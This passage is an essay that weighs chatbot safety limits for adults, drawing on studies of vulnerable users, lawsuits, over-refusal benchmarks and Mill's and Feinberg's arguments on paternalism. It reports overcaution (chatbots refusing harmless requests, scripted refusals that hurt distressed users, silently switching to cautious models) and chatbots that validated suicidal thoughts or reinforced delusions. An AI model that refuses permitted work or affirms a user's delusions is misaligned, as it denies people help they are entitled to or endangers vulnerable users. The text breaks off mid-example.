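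This need not be inconsistent. The forum user who called some filters "absolutely necessary" could accept a rule against helping with violence and still object that ChatGPT misapplied it to a fictional character's private thoughts. Users would be inconsistent only if they supported a rule, agreed that their own request fell under it, and demanded an exception anyway.

A company can learn from polls whether people accept a rule, but not whether its chatbot applies the rule to the right requests. Individual complaints are better evidence of that, even when they come from a small and angry minority.

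## Whom do the limits protect, and whom do they affect by mistake?

A company that restricts adults for their own good should be able to show that some users are in danger and that the limit helps them. Many people in distress use chatbots, and newer models answer them more safely than older ones. It is much less certain how often chatbots harm people, and there is very little evidence that limits leave users better off. Some refusals hurt the people they are supposed to protect, and others affect people who were never at risk.

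### How many users are vulnerable

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share shows signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in more than one of these groups. ChatGPT now has a billion weekly users, so if these shares still hold, about 1.5 million people a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 1.5 million show signs of heightened attachment, and 700,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

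OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it counts them could change the figures a lot. It defines attachment fairly narrowly, looking for signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, so a person who simply enjoys talking to ChatGPT should not count.

The estimates show how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. People have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some may benefit from telling one about them. The three categories also leave out some vulnerable users, such as someone with an eating disorder who asks for a fasting plan without mentioning the disorder.

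### What heavy use does to people

Controlled studies of ordinary users have found small effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before.

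People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels on each measure. But Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people talked to it, and somebody having a bad month may talk to ChatGPT more. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain why participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less.

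The comparisons that used random assignment are less alarming. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those given a free choice of topic, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a similarly small effect. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse among people who had discussed emotional issues with an AI than among those who had discussed politics.

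Participants in these experiments used chatbots little compared with someone who is truly dependent on them. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had chosen a companion chatbot for themselves. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them answered a follow-up survey about a year later.

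People who used the chatbot intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and continued heavy use went with lower well-being. The link was weak. For a user whose initial intensity was one standard deviation above average, continued use was associated with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Heavy users also spent less time with other people, which accounted for most of the link between use and well-being. However, Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so isolation may have led people to the chatbot rather than the other way round.

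All these results are averages, which could hide severe harm to a few people. If OpenAI's estimates applied to Fang and colleagues' sample, one or two participants would show signs of suicidal planning in a typical week, and perhaps one would show signs of psychosis or mania. A study of that size can show that chatbots are not making most users miserable, but it would probably miss a danger that affects only one person in a thousand.

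Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Difficulty with self-control was the most common problem, and about 13 per cent of posts concerned relapse, recovery or support. The posts cannot show how common addiction is, because people who can stop easily have no reason to join these communities. But somebody who has repeatedly tried and failed to stop is using the chatbot against their considered wishes, so a soft paternalist would have some grounds for stepping in.

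Teenagers' accounts are more mixed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots, all of which a language model had judged likely to be by teenagers. Users described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence and trouble at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief, so reminding them that it is only an AI may not protect them much.

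### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

The most serious accounts of harm come from lawsuits and medical reports, which rarely establish what the chatbot caused. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his thoughts of self-harm. *Friend or Tool?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) quotes their complaint, which says that when he told ChatGPT life was meaningless, it replied that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way".

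OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes failed to "behave as intended in sensitive situations", and said it was strengthening its safeguards in long conversations. In its court response that November, the company denied causing Raine's death and argued that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. If so, those referrals may help OpenAI's legal defence, but they were not enough to protect him.

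State governments have since taken up the issue. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of its users. Florida sued that month, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Private cases are also continuing, and a court has combined several of them into a single proceeding in California, according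 to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*.

Even when a death is well documented, it is unclear what a stricter chatbot would have changed. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If ChatGPT had refused to discuss them, she might have turned to one of these people, or she might have told nobody.

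Doctors have begun to publish cases in which they could read the patient's conversations with the chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so the chatbot seems to have made it worse rather than started it.

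*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not been sleeping, and doctors tested her extensively for a physical illness.

Most other cases have reached the public through journalists. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of such reports, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had contributed. The review cautions that journalists and relatives inferred the dependence described in these stories without any clinical measure. Together, the cases are good evidence that chatbots can reinforce a dangerous state of mind, but they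 cannot show how often this happens or how often chatbots help people in distress.

### Do limits work?

A company can show that its chatbot gives safer answers without showing that users are better off as a result, and nearly all the available evidence is about the answers.

One of OpenAI's tests of its October 2025 update bears directly on safety routing. Clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model whose users had objected to being switched. The table shows how many fewer undesired responses they found from GPT-5, along with OpenAI's automated scores for GPT-5 before and after the update.

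| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o (clinicians) | Responses meeting OpenAI's standards (automated tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

These results give OpenAI a reasonable case for moving someone in acute distress away from GPT-4o. But the clinicians still found undesired responses from the new GPT-5, roughly half as many as from GPT-4o or slightly more. The automated scores look much better, partly because they compare the new GPT-5 with an earlier version of GPT-5. OpenAI wrote the standards, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates would be lower in ordinary use.

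Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a larger and more independent test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and fictional users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Other AI models judged the responses using criteria Transluce had developed with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so in 69 to 82 per cent. Newer models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

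The newer models did worse when a simulated user presented their situation as a task. Some helped with fiction about suicide even when details suggested it was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that", Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios in *Study* (2026).

Yet the game designer on OpenAI's forum got a helpline every time the word "suicide" appeared in a list of achievements. Chatbots therefore fail to protect some suicidal users while also interrupting people who are only writing about suicide. Making chatbots stricter across the board would protect some of the first group but frustrate more of the second. Both groups would benefit if the model could better tell them apart.

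Safeguards can also fail after a company has announced them. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five areas, and judged it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some of the promised guardrails were not working. One especially serious failure involved the notifications OpenAI offers parents about their teenagers' safety. Chakarian (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the suicide safeguards did not alert them.

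Human review does not guarantee protection either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to read.

None of these tests followed real users over time, so they provide no evidence that limits prevented a suicide, shortened a psychotic episode or reduced dependence. There is a little evidence about limits on warmth. *Neural steering vectors* compared an AI that sought a relationship with the user with one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking version made people feel slightly better in the moment, but after a month there was no detectable difference in their emotional or social health. Making the chatbot more distant would have given these users slightly less pleasure and no measurable benefit, although the result may not apply well to people who are already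 dependent. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues offers slightly more support for limits, since people with a less sycophantic chatbot were a little more satisfied with their human relationships.

Companies such as OpenAI could find out more by giving each new safeguard to a random half of users first and comparing how often people in each half later show signs of distress. Suicides are too rare to compare this way, and some people would object to an experiment on users in crisis. But companies already introduce safeguards gradually, and choosing at random who gets them first need not delay anyone's protection by much.

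### What child safety experts want from a chatbot

People who work with vulnerable children can judge whether an answer is likely to help, even without tracking any child over time. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners in the United States. Each practitioner saw two or three invented messages from young people in trouble, with two real chatbot responses to each message.

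The practitioners' most alarming examples were of chatbots that answered too readily. In one message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested gifts without mentioning the age difference. In another, a student who had failed a test asked where to find high bridges, and a chatbot gave locations. A simple filter would miss both responses because the danger depended on who was asking and why.

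But the practitioners also thought refusing could do harm. One called a refusal "a missed opportunity" and "just dismissive". Another worried about children who have always heard they have nobody to rely on. If such a child finally asks for help and a chatbot turns them away, they may conclude there is no point in asking anyone.

Standard safety advice had problems too. Several responses told children to talk to a parent, which could be dangerous if the parent is harming them or has an addiction. One practitioner thought that the child with the 33-year-old partner would never call a sexual assault hotline, because the name implies violence and the child may not see the relationship as violent. Long lists of advice were also unlikely to help a frightened child who would stop reading after the first paragraph.

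The practitioners valued responses that stated the danger plainly, acknowledged how the child felt and asked questions before giving advice. They liked one that told the 14-year-old the age difference was a concern. Most wanted the chatbot to help the child reach a trusted adult or a suitable service, not to act as a therapist. A few accepted that it might have to do more for a child with nobody else to turn to.

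A chatbot that follows this advice still imposes limits. It withholds the locations of bridges, but it also tries to help by asking the student what happened. The practitioners sometimes disagreed about what would help. When a chatbot advised one child to speak to their mother, one practitioner approved and another thought it could be very dangerous. Cha and colleagues used single messages that adults wrote with the help of AI, so the study provides informed opinion about how children might react rather than evidence of how they do.

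### When a refusal hurts the person it is meant to protect

Adults in distress can also take a refusal as rejection. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the resulting harm "abrupt refusal secondary harm", since it comes from the safety measure rather than the original problem. They suggest that it happens in stages. A person confides in a chatbot over time and comes to feel safe with it. When the person discloses something serious enough to trigger a safeguard, a scripted message replaces the sympathetic replies they were used to. The person may then feel ashamed or abandoned, and become less willing to seek help from anyone.

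Ni and Yang base this account on research into psychotherapy, where a therapist who suddenly ends treatment without preparing the client may be guilty of abandonment. They acknowledge that a chatbot is not a therapist, and their only new data is a user's post on the Chinese social network RedNote. Their account is a plausible hypothesis about people attached to a chatbot, but it does not show how many of them a refusal harms.

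Tang and colleagues provide some direct evidence from interviews. One participant felt "kind of betrayed" when ChatGPT refused to help during an online quarrel. They later accepted that it was "just a machine trying to be safe", but "still felt like nobody could help me". Another went to Gemini after ChatGPT's refusals and found it somewhat more helpful, so in that case the limit only moved the conversation to a different company's chatbot.

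The recommended alternatives did not suit some participants. A woman with a disability used ChatGPT partly to save her limited energy for the people in her life, and said that without it she would just be "more alone and more sad". When the chatbot refused to help and suggested a walk outside, she found it insulting and sometimes distressing. She was also afraid to call a crisis line because the operator might send the police to her home.

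Mental health professionals viewed refusals more favourably than users did. On the survey's seven-point scale, they rated the effects at 4.07 on average, about neutral, while users rated them at 3.64. Most of the professionals interviewed thought that a chatbot should refer a person in crisis to a human, even if the person felt hung up on, because nobody could be sure what it might say instead. Their caution is reasonable, but they were comparing an unpredictable chatbot with a referral, and a person who distrusts doctors or cannot afford one may have no other help.

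The law may also make this kind of response harder to change. Tang and colleagues note that a California law requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They worry that such rules encourage companies to use standard messages that are easy to defend in court.

Repeating a refusal seems to make matters worse. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot gave the same refusal word for word, users either escalated or stopped talking. A user who stops may have calmed down, but the company can't tell, and a safety test that counts refusals will record a success.

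### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Many refusals affect people who were never in danger. To measure these mistakes, researchers ask chatbots harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, introduced by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023, contains 250 such questions, including how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe requests, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38 per cent of the harmless questions outright.

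In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 AI-written prompts that seem harmful but are not. They found that models that refused more harmful requests generally also refused more harmless ones. Developers at the time could not easily reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other. Safe completion, which rewards a model for giving the most helpful answer it safely can, is partly an attempt to avoid this trade-off.

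The results of such tests depend on what the designers consider harmless. Cha and colleagues criticise a children's benchmark that treats "What happens if someone drinks too much alcohol at a party?" as a question to refuse. A teenager who asks this may be with a friend who has passed out. Most parents would probably be glad if a model answered, but it would lose a mark for doing so.

Recent refusal rates vary so much by model and subject that a single average would be misleading. *RefusalBench* showed that some models refuse almost no biology research prompts and others refuse nearly all of them. Some of this strictness is probably deliberate, since developers worry about biological weapons, but it means biologists are among the people most likely to lose help with legitimate work. Refusals are far less common in general use. In Kireyev's older sample, GPT-4o refused about 3.6 per cent of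 opening requests, and some of those refusals were surely justified.

Apart from biology, mistakes seem most common where harmless and harmful requests use the same words, as with sex, medicine, and fiction about violence or suicide. In Pasch's Arena data, OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag most of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. The tool is imperfect, but this finding suggests that many of the refusals were unnecessary.

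Such mistakes are hard to avoid because so few users are in crisis. OpenAI compares detecting them to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary users in a week, those users would outnumber the 0.15 per cent who show explicit signs of suicidal planning by more than six to one. The company could flag fewer ordinary users by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more people in danger. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

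There is less evidence about which groups suffer most from over-refusal. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra gave an older ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5, short biographies of invented users. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the user was young, female or Asian American. This shows that a model can respond differently to the same request depending on who seems to be asking, although the requests in this study were not harmless.

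Tang and colleagues' interviews suggest that chatbots can also misread users whose beliefs are unfamiliar. One participant was discussing how to use a prayer in a ritual when ChatGPT told her, "I can't break curses for you". She had not asked it to, and she blamed "Western normative frameworks" for the misunderstanding. One case cannot establish a pattern, but it is plausible that a model more often misreads people whose religion, slang or work is uncommon in its training data.

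More context could help chatbots avoid restricting people who don't need it and missing people who do. OpenAI has added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, people in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries. A limit that targets the right conversations may therefore go unnoticed by almost all other users.

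## When is it justified to restrict adults for their own good?

A provider that restricts an adult's conversation to protect them needs a good reason to override their choice. It also needs to be right often enough about who is in danger, because it will restrict many people by mistake. Philosophers have mostly argued about what counts as a good reason. Doctors, who have to treat patients before they are sure of the diagnosis, have a simple formula for taking such mistakes into account.

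### The case against restriction

The argument against restriction has three premises: competent adults may take risks that fall mainly on themselves, they know their own circumstances better than a provider does, and a chatbot exposes them only to words, which are a mild risk. If all three are true, a provider may warn an adult about a request but should not refuse it for the adult's own good.

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave the classic defence of people's right to take their own risks. He thought others could offer advice, even unasked, but that each adult must be "the final judge". In his view, the mistakes people make by ignoring good advice do less harm than letting others impose their idea of what is good for them. Feinberg relied less on consequences. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought people must be left to decide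 what to do with their lives, even when they risk them rashly, because their lives belong to them.

Mill and Feinberg did not mean their objections to paternalism to cover a person in crisis. Mill would warn people about a possible danger rather than stop them, unless they were delirious or in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevented them from thinking properly. Feinberg protected only choices that were "voluntary enough", and required more voluntariness when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse. A choice is less voluntary if the person is under pressure, has a relevant fact wrong, is too upset to think clearly or has hardly considered it. By this standard, an adult needs very little reflection to stay up until 3 a.m. talking to a chatbot, but someone who asks about suicide methods an hour after a break-up would need far more than people can usually manage in that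 state.

Dependence is a harder case. Some people, including some of those Zhu and colleagues studied, have tried and failed to give up a chatbot, and a limit could help them carry out their own decision. But most heavy users have not decided to quit, and a company that treated frequent use as proof of dependence would override an ordinary preference.

Arneson thinks it is sometimes right to override even a fully voluntary choice. A seat belt law barely reduces drivers' control over their lives, unlike a theocracy that dictates almost every choice. He argues that it is "fanaticism" to rule out a trivial interference on principle when it would prevent an enormous loss. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope also defends some hard paternalism, but only under strict conditions, including strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent, and no morally preferable alternative that restricts people less.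 The person must also have little stake in the freedom they lose, or an irrational attachment to it.

Pope's test is so demanding that refusing to help the adult who wants to fast for ten days for religious reasons would fail it. The danger is significant, but the person has a serious and rational interest in choosing, and a chatbot could explain the medical risks and ask about eating disorders before giving a plan. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can weaken people's control over their own lives, lists other responses that stop short of refusal, such as recommending that the user check with a doctor, or asking what matters most to them and leaving the decision to them.

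The claim about knowledge holds up well in ordinary cases. Mill thought that the most ordinary person knew their own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else could. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong in general or just wrong about the individual. The game designer who kept getting helplines is a fair example. But people who know their own circumstances may still be wrong about how two drugs interact, which is a good reason to give them more information. Someone in a suicidal crisis may also be wrong about their circumstances, and believe, for example, that nobody would miss them. A delusional person may be even more mistaken, and then the answers of a chatbot with very little information may still be closer to the facts.

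Mill treated a person's voluntary choice as evidence that they find the thing chosen desirable, or at least bearable, but that evidence is weaker if the seller helped to create the desire. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports randomised trials in which an AI that sought a relationship with its users left them more distressed at separation and more eager for future companionship, even though they felt less understood.

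Users aren't helpless against this influence, since people in the same trials resisted an AI that pursued a relationship too strongly. Friends and novelists also make people want more of their company, and few people think this cancels the right to choose them. The finding that a chatbot can create this desire is a better reason to change the behaviour that creates it than to refuse the people who feel it. For example, a company could stop its chatbot from acting hurt when someone leaves without limiting what adults may talk about.

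The claim that words are a mild risk matters most to free speech groups. *The case for treating adults as adults*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American campaign group, argues that adults should have "the freedom to err" because they decide what to ask a chatbot, which responses to keep and how to use them. FIRE fears that if lawsuits over chatbots succeed, developers will have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users and treat every adult as though they were on suicide watch. Mill offers some support for FIRE's position, because he thought that people who are free to do something at their own risk must also be free to discuss it and advise one another about it.

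FIRE's claim holds for nearly all fiction and most information, because a reader has to do a great deal after reading a lock-picking scene before anybody comes to harm. The claim is weaker when the information is all a person still needs in order to act, as when somebody in despair asks where to find a high bridge. It is also weaker for long conversations, because a chatbot responds to one person and can agree with that person's delusion every day for months. FIRE compares the alarm about chatbots to the complaints about Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which led to no formal penalties and soon seemed overblown, but every listener heard the same play, and it ended. Other fears about new media may have been exaggerated, but that is weak evidence that this one is. FIRE itself accepts that adults are "neither impervious to nor helpless before" AI's influence.

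### The case for restriction

The best reason to restrict an adult is that their judgment is impaired and they may be about to do something irreversible. A person in a suicidal crisis or a manic episode may want something they would reject a week later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one defence of paternalism is that a restriction now can preserve a person's ability to make their own decisions later. This reason supports a short restriction much better than a permanent one, because it doesn't apply once the person has recovered or turns out to have been thinking clearly.

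It also supports only measures that work. Mill's bystander keeps a man out of the river by grabbing him before he crosses an unsafe bridge, but a chatbot that stops talking leaves the user in the same danger. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) sorts the limitations that a chatbot might admit to someone with suicidal thoughts, such as being unable to check on them tomorrow or call the emergency services. If a chatbot can do neither, its provider has a strong reason to put the person in touch with somebody who can, but a much weaker reason to end the conversation.

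Providers may also have a duty to restrict users because they helped cause the harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) has drafted a model bill for American lawmakers that deliberately covers adults as well as children. EPIC argues that chatbots are "products, not people", and that their makers should be liable for injuries just as the maker of a charger is liable for a fire it causes. FIRE replies that these products consist of speech, and that courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effects of their words on people who choose to listen. Rappers and broadcasters, for example, aren't liable for what their lyrics or reports of violence lead people to do.

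Neither a charger nor a rapper is a very good comparison for a chatbot. A charger can start a fire whatever its owner believes, while a chatbot's words harm an adult mostly through what the adult believes or does. And unlike a rapper, a chatbot may be writing to one person who has just mentioned wanting to die. A closer comparison may be a bartender who refuses a drunk customer another whisky, both to protect the customer, which is paternalistic, and to avoid contributing to the harm. A company can give both reasons for stopping its chatbot from confirming a delusion. It cannot give the second for stopping it from writing a love scene, because there is no harm to contribute to.

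The case for restrictions is stronger when the provider has a financial interest in overuse. Mill thought alcohol sellers had an interest in encouraging drunkenness. He called this "a real evil" and thought it justified restrictions on the sellers that would otherwise have violated liberty. But he rejected a ban, because people who drank sensibly needed the same sellers. Companies that profit when people talk to a chatbot for longer have a similar conflict of interest. Mill's reasoning would support rules against chatbots that flatter users or plead with them to stay, but not a ban on companion chatbots for adults.

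*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) goes further and proposes making the companies behind chatbots fiduciaries, who owe their users care and loyalty as a lawyer does to a client. They could still try to keep users engaged, but would have to put users' interests first. One objection is that a fiduciary chatbot might refuse to recommend a vape because vaping is bad for people. That depends on what loyalty requires. A good lawyer tells clients when a plan is foolish but usually still helps them carry it out if it is legal. A loyal chatbot could likewise mention the health risks and still compare the vapes.

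Defenders of limits also point out that a provider cannot see which users are vulnerable. This is true, but it supports some limits and counts against others. Mill faced the same problem with poisons, which people bought for useful purposes as well as for murder. He accepted warning labels and a seller's register of buyers' names and purposes. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, since this would always be expensive and sometimes make legitimate purchases impossible. He also opposed cutting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because it inconvenienced everyone on account of a few and treated workers like children.

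By the same reasoning, a provider that can't tell which users are vulnerable may impose small burdens on everyone, such as a one-sentence warning or a question about why the user wants to know. It would need a much better reason to withhold the answer from everyone.

### What restriction costs

A restriction also insults the competent adults it limits by mistake. Mill predicted that people of independent character would rebel against attempts to make them prudent, and would make a show of doing the opposite. Similarly, one participant in Cox and colleagues' experiment felt like staying up to spite the algorithm. The insult matters little if the restriction saves a life, but it does matter when the restriction achieves nothing, and far more people are insulted than helped.

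Restrictions can also cut people in danger off from help. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* quotes an anonymous commenter who wrote of ChatGPT, "It saved my life". It had mattered to the commenter that they could say openly that they were suicidal without anyone calling the police or raising an alert. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, and Sophie Rottenberg, who also confided only in ChatGPT, died. Privacy may have helped the commenter but harmed her. If a company alerts someone whenever a user mentions suicide, it will reach some people who have told nobody else, but it will also teach others not to mention it.

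Some users will also move to a less careful service or find a way around the limit. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overly restrictive responses can lead people to disengage or work around them, but that a chatbot that simply complies fails in its duty of care. A limit does not protect someone who has gone elsewhere, so the risk that users will leave is a reason to restrict less harshly. But it is a poor reason to copy the least careful competitor, because some people will stay, and a suicidal crisis can pass in the time it takes to look for another chatbot.

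### Does a company's refusal limit anyone's liberty?

Mill and Feinberg were mainly concerned with the power of the state and of society as a whole, and Feinberg wrote specifically about criminal law. A company whose chatbot refuses to write a story has no power to impose criminal penalties. Mill also thought people were entitled to avoid someone whose conduct they thought foolish, and a company could claim the same right when it declines a request.

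FIRE's position also supports companies. FIRE argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects both the user who writes a prompt and the developer whose design shapes the response. If so, OpenAI is as free to leave erotica out of ChatGPT as a publisher is to leave it out of its catalogue. FIRE's article opposes lawsuits and regulation, not limits that companies choose to set, so a user who quotes it against safety routing goes beyond what the article argues.

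Still, a refusal can be paternalistic without seriously limiting liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes narrow paternalism, which concerns only coercion by the state, from broad paternalism, which also includes actions by hospitals and private individuals. Someone who hides a friend's cigarettes is acting paternalistically, though the friend can buy more. How serious the interference is depends largely on how easily the person can get the thing elsewhere. Mill likewise argued that sellers could be left free as long as buyers could go to someone else.

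Chatbot users can often switch to another chatbot when one refuses a request, because companies differ widely in what they refuse and people can run some models on their own computers. One company's refusal is then more of an inconvenience than a restriction. But alternatives are less useful to somebody who has spent a year building a relationship or a way of working with one model, as many GPT-4o users had. They also disappear if a law, or fear of the same lawsuits, leads every company to adopt the same limit. The companies' refusals then affect adults much as a ban would, and FIRE's argument applies in full.

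People also have to know about a limit before they can switch chatbots to avoid it. An open refusal gives them a reason to look elsewhere, but if ChatGPT silently switches to a more cautious model, they may think they have received the best answer available. A hidden limit therefore interferes with their choice more than an open one, even if it withholds less.

The easier it is for adults to get an answer elsewhere, the less a company wrongs them by refusing to give it, and the less the refusal protects them. A company therefore cannot consistently defend a limit by claiming both that the limit keeps people safe and that anyone who dislikes it can use another chatbot.

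### Can people consent in advance?

Homer's Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. A chatbot user could make a similar arrangement while well. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, May 2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a friend, relative or caregiver. OpenAI may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers find signs of a serious risk of self-harm.

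Consent given in advance can make an intervention much less paternalistic. Arneson describes Feinberg's view that people have authority over their own future and may commit themselves now to something they will later resist. A user who chose a trusted contact in March has agreed to the call that OpenAI makes in June, even if it makes them furious.

Gratitude afterwards has less force. Arneson imagines young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. Feinberg's principles would still protect their choice, because protection depends on how voluntary the choice is when they make it. The man who told Tang and colleagues that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help gave evidence that the referral did him good, but being glad later does not mean he consented to it.

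The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser kind of consent, called hypothetical consent. We all know that we could become depressed, so if we thought about it, we would all agree to brief interventions against suicide that gave others time to find out whether we were ill. This is plausible for a short delay or the offer of a helpline, but less so for a call to the police. The disabled woman in Tang and colleagues' study feared such a call and would probably have refused it if asked on a good day. A company has less excuse for relying on hypothetical consent when it can ask people what they want.

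Advance consent also has limits. Mill argued that nobody can sell themselves into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give it up altogether. He also thought that people should be able to withdraw from almost any agreement that didn't involve money. But if users can instantly cancel the limits they agreed to, they can do so during the crisis they were preparing for. Delaying cancellation by a day or two would be a reasonable compromise, since it would get the person through the worst hours without binding them for long.

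The people who most need such an arrangement may also never set it up, because they are isolated or do not expect to need it. OpenAI will still have to decide what to do about users who have not named anyone, usually without knowing whether they are in danger.

### A rule for uncertain cases

Suppose that a provider puts the probability that a user is at risk at p. If the user is at risk, intervening brings a benefit B. If not, it imposes a cost C. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, so the provider should intervene when the benefit is larger, which is when

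p > C/(B + C)

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, credit the rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who proposed it in the 1970s, and give the example of a patient with a 20 per cent chance of needing treatment. Treating this patient makes sense only if failing to treat someone who needs it would be at least four times as bad as treating someone who does not.

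Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 0.15 per cent are at risk, matching OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 per cent of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

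Only 11.9 per cent of the people the detector flags are at risk, even though it seems very accurate. If the provider intervenes with everyone flagged, it will make about 7.4 unneeded interventions for each needed one. It should do this only if the benefit of helping one person at risk is more than 7.4 times the harm of bothering one person who is not.

Whether a restriction is justified depends on the intervention. Suppose a person at risk would gain 20 units of benefit from either seeing a helpline number or having the conversation ended. Everybody else would lose 1 unit from the annoyance of seeing the number, but 10 from losing the conversation. These values are invented to show how the rule works.

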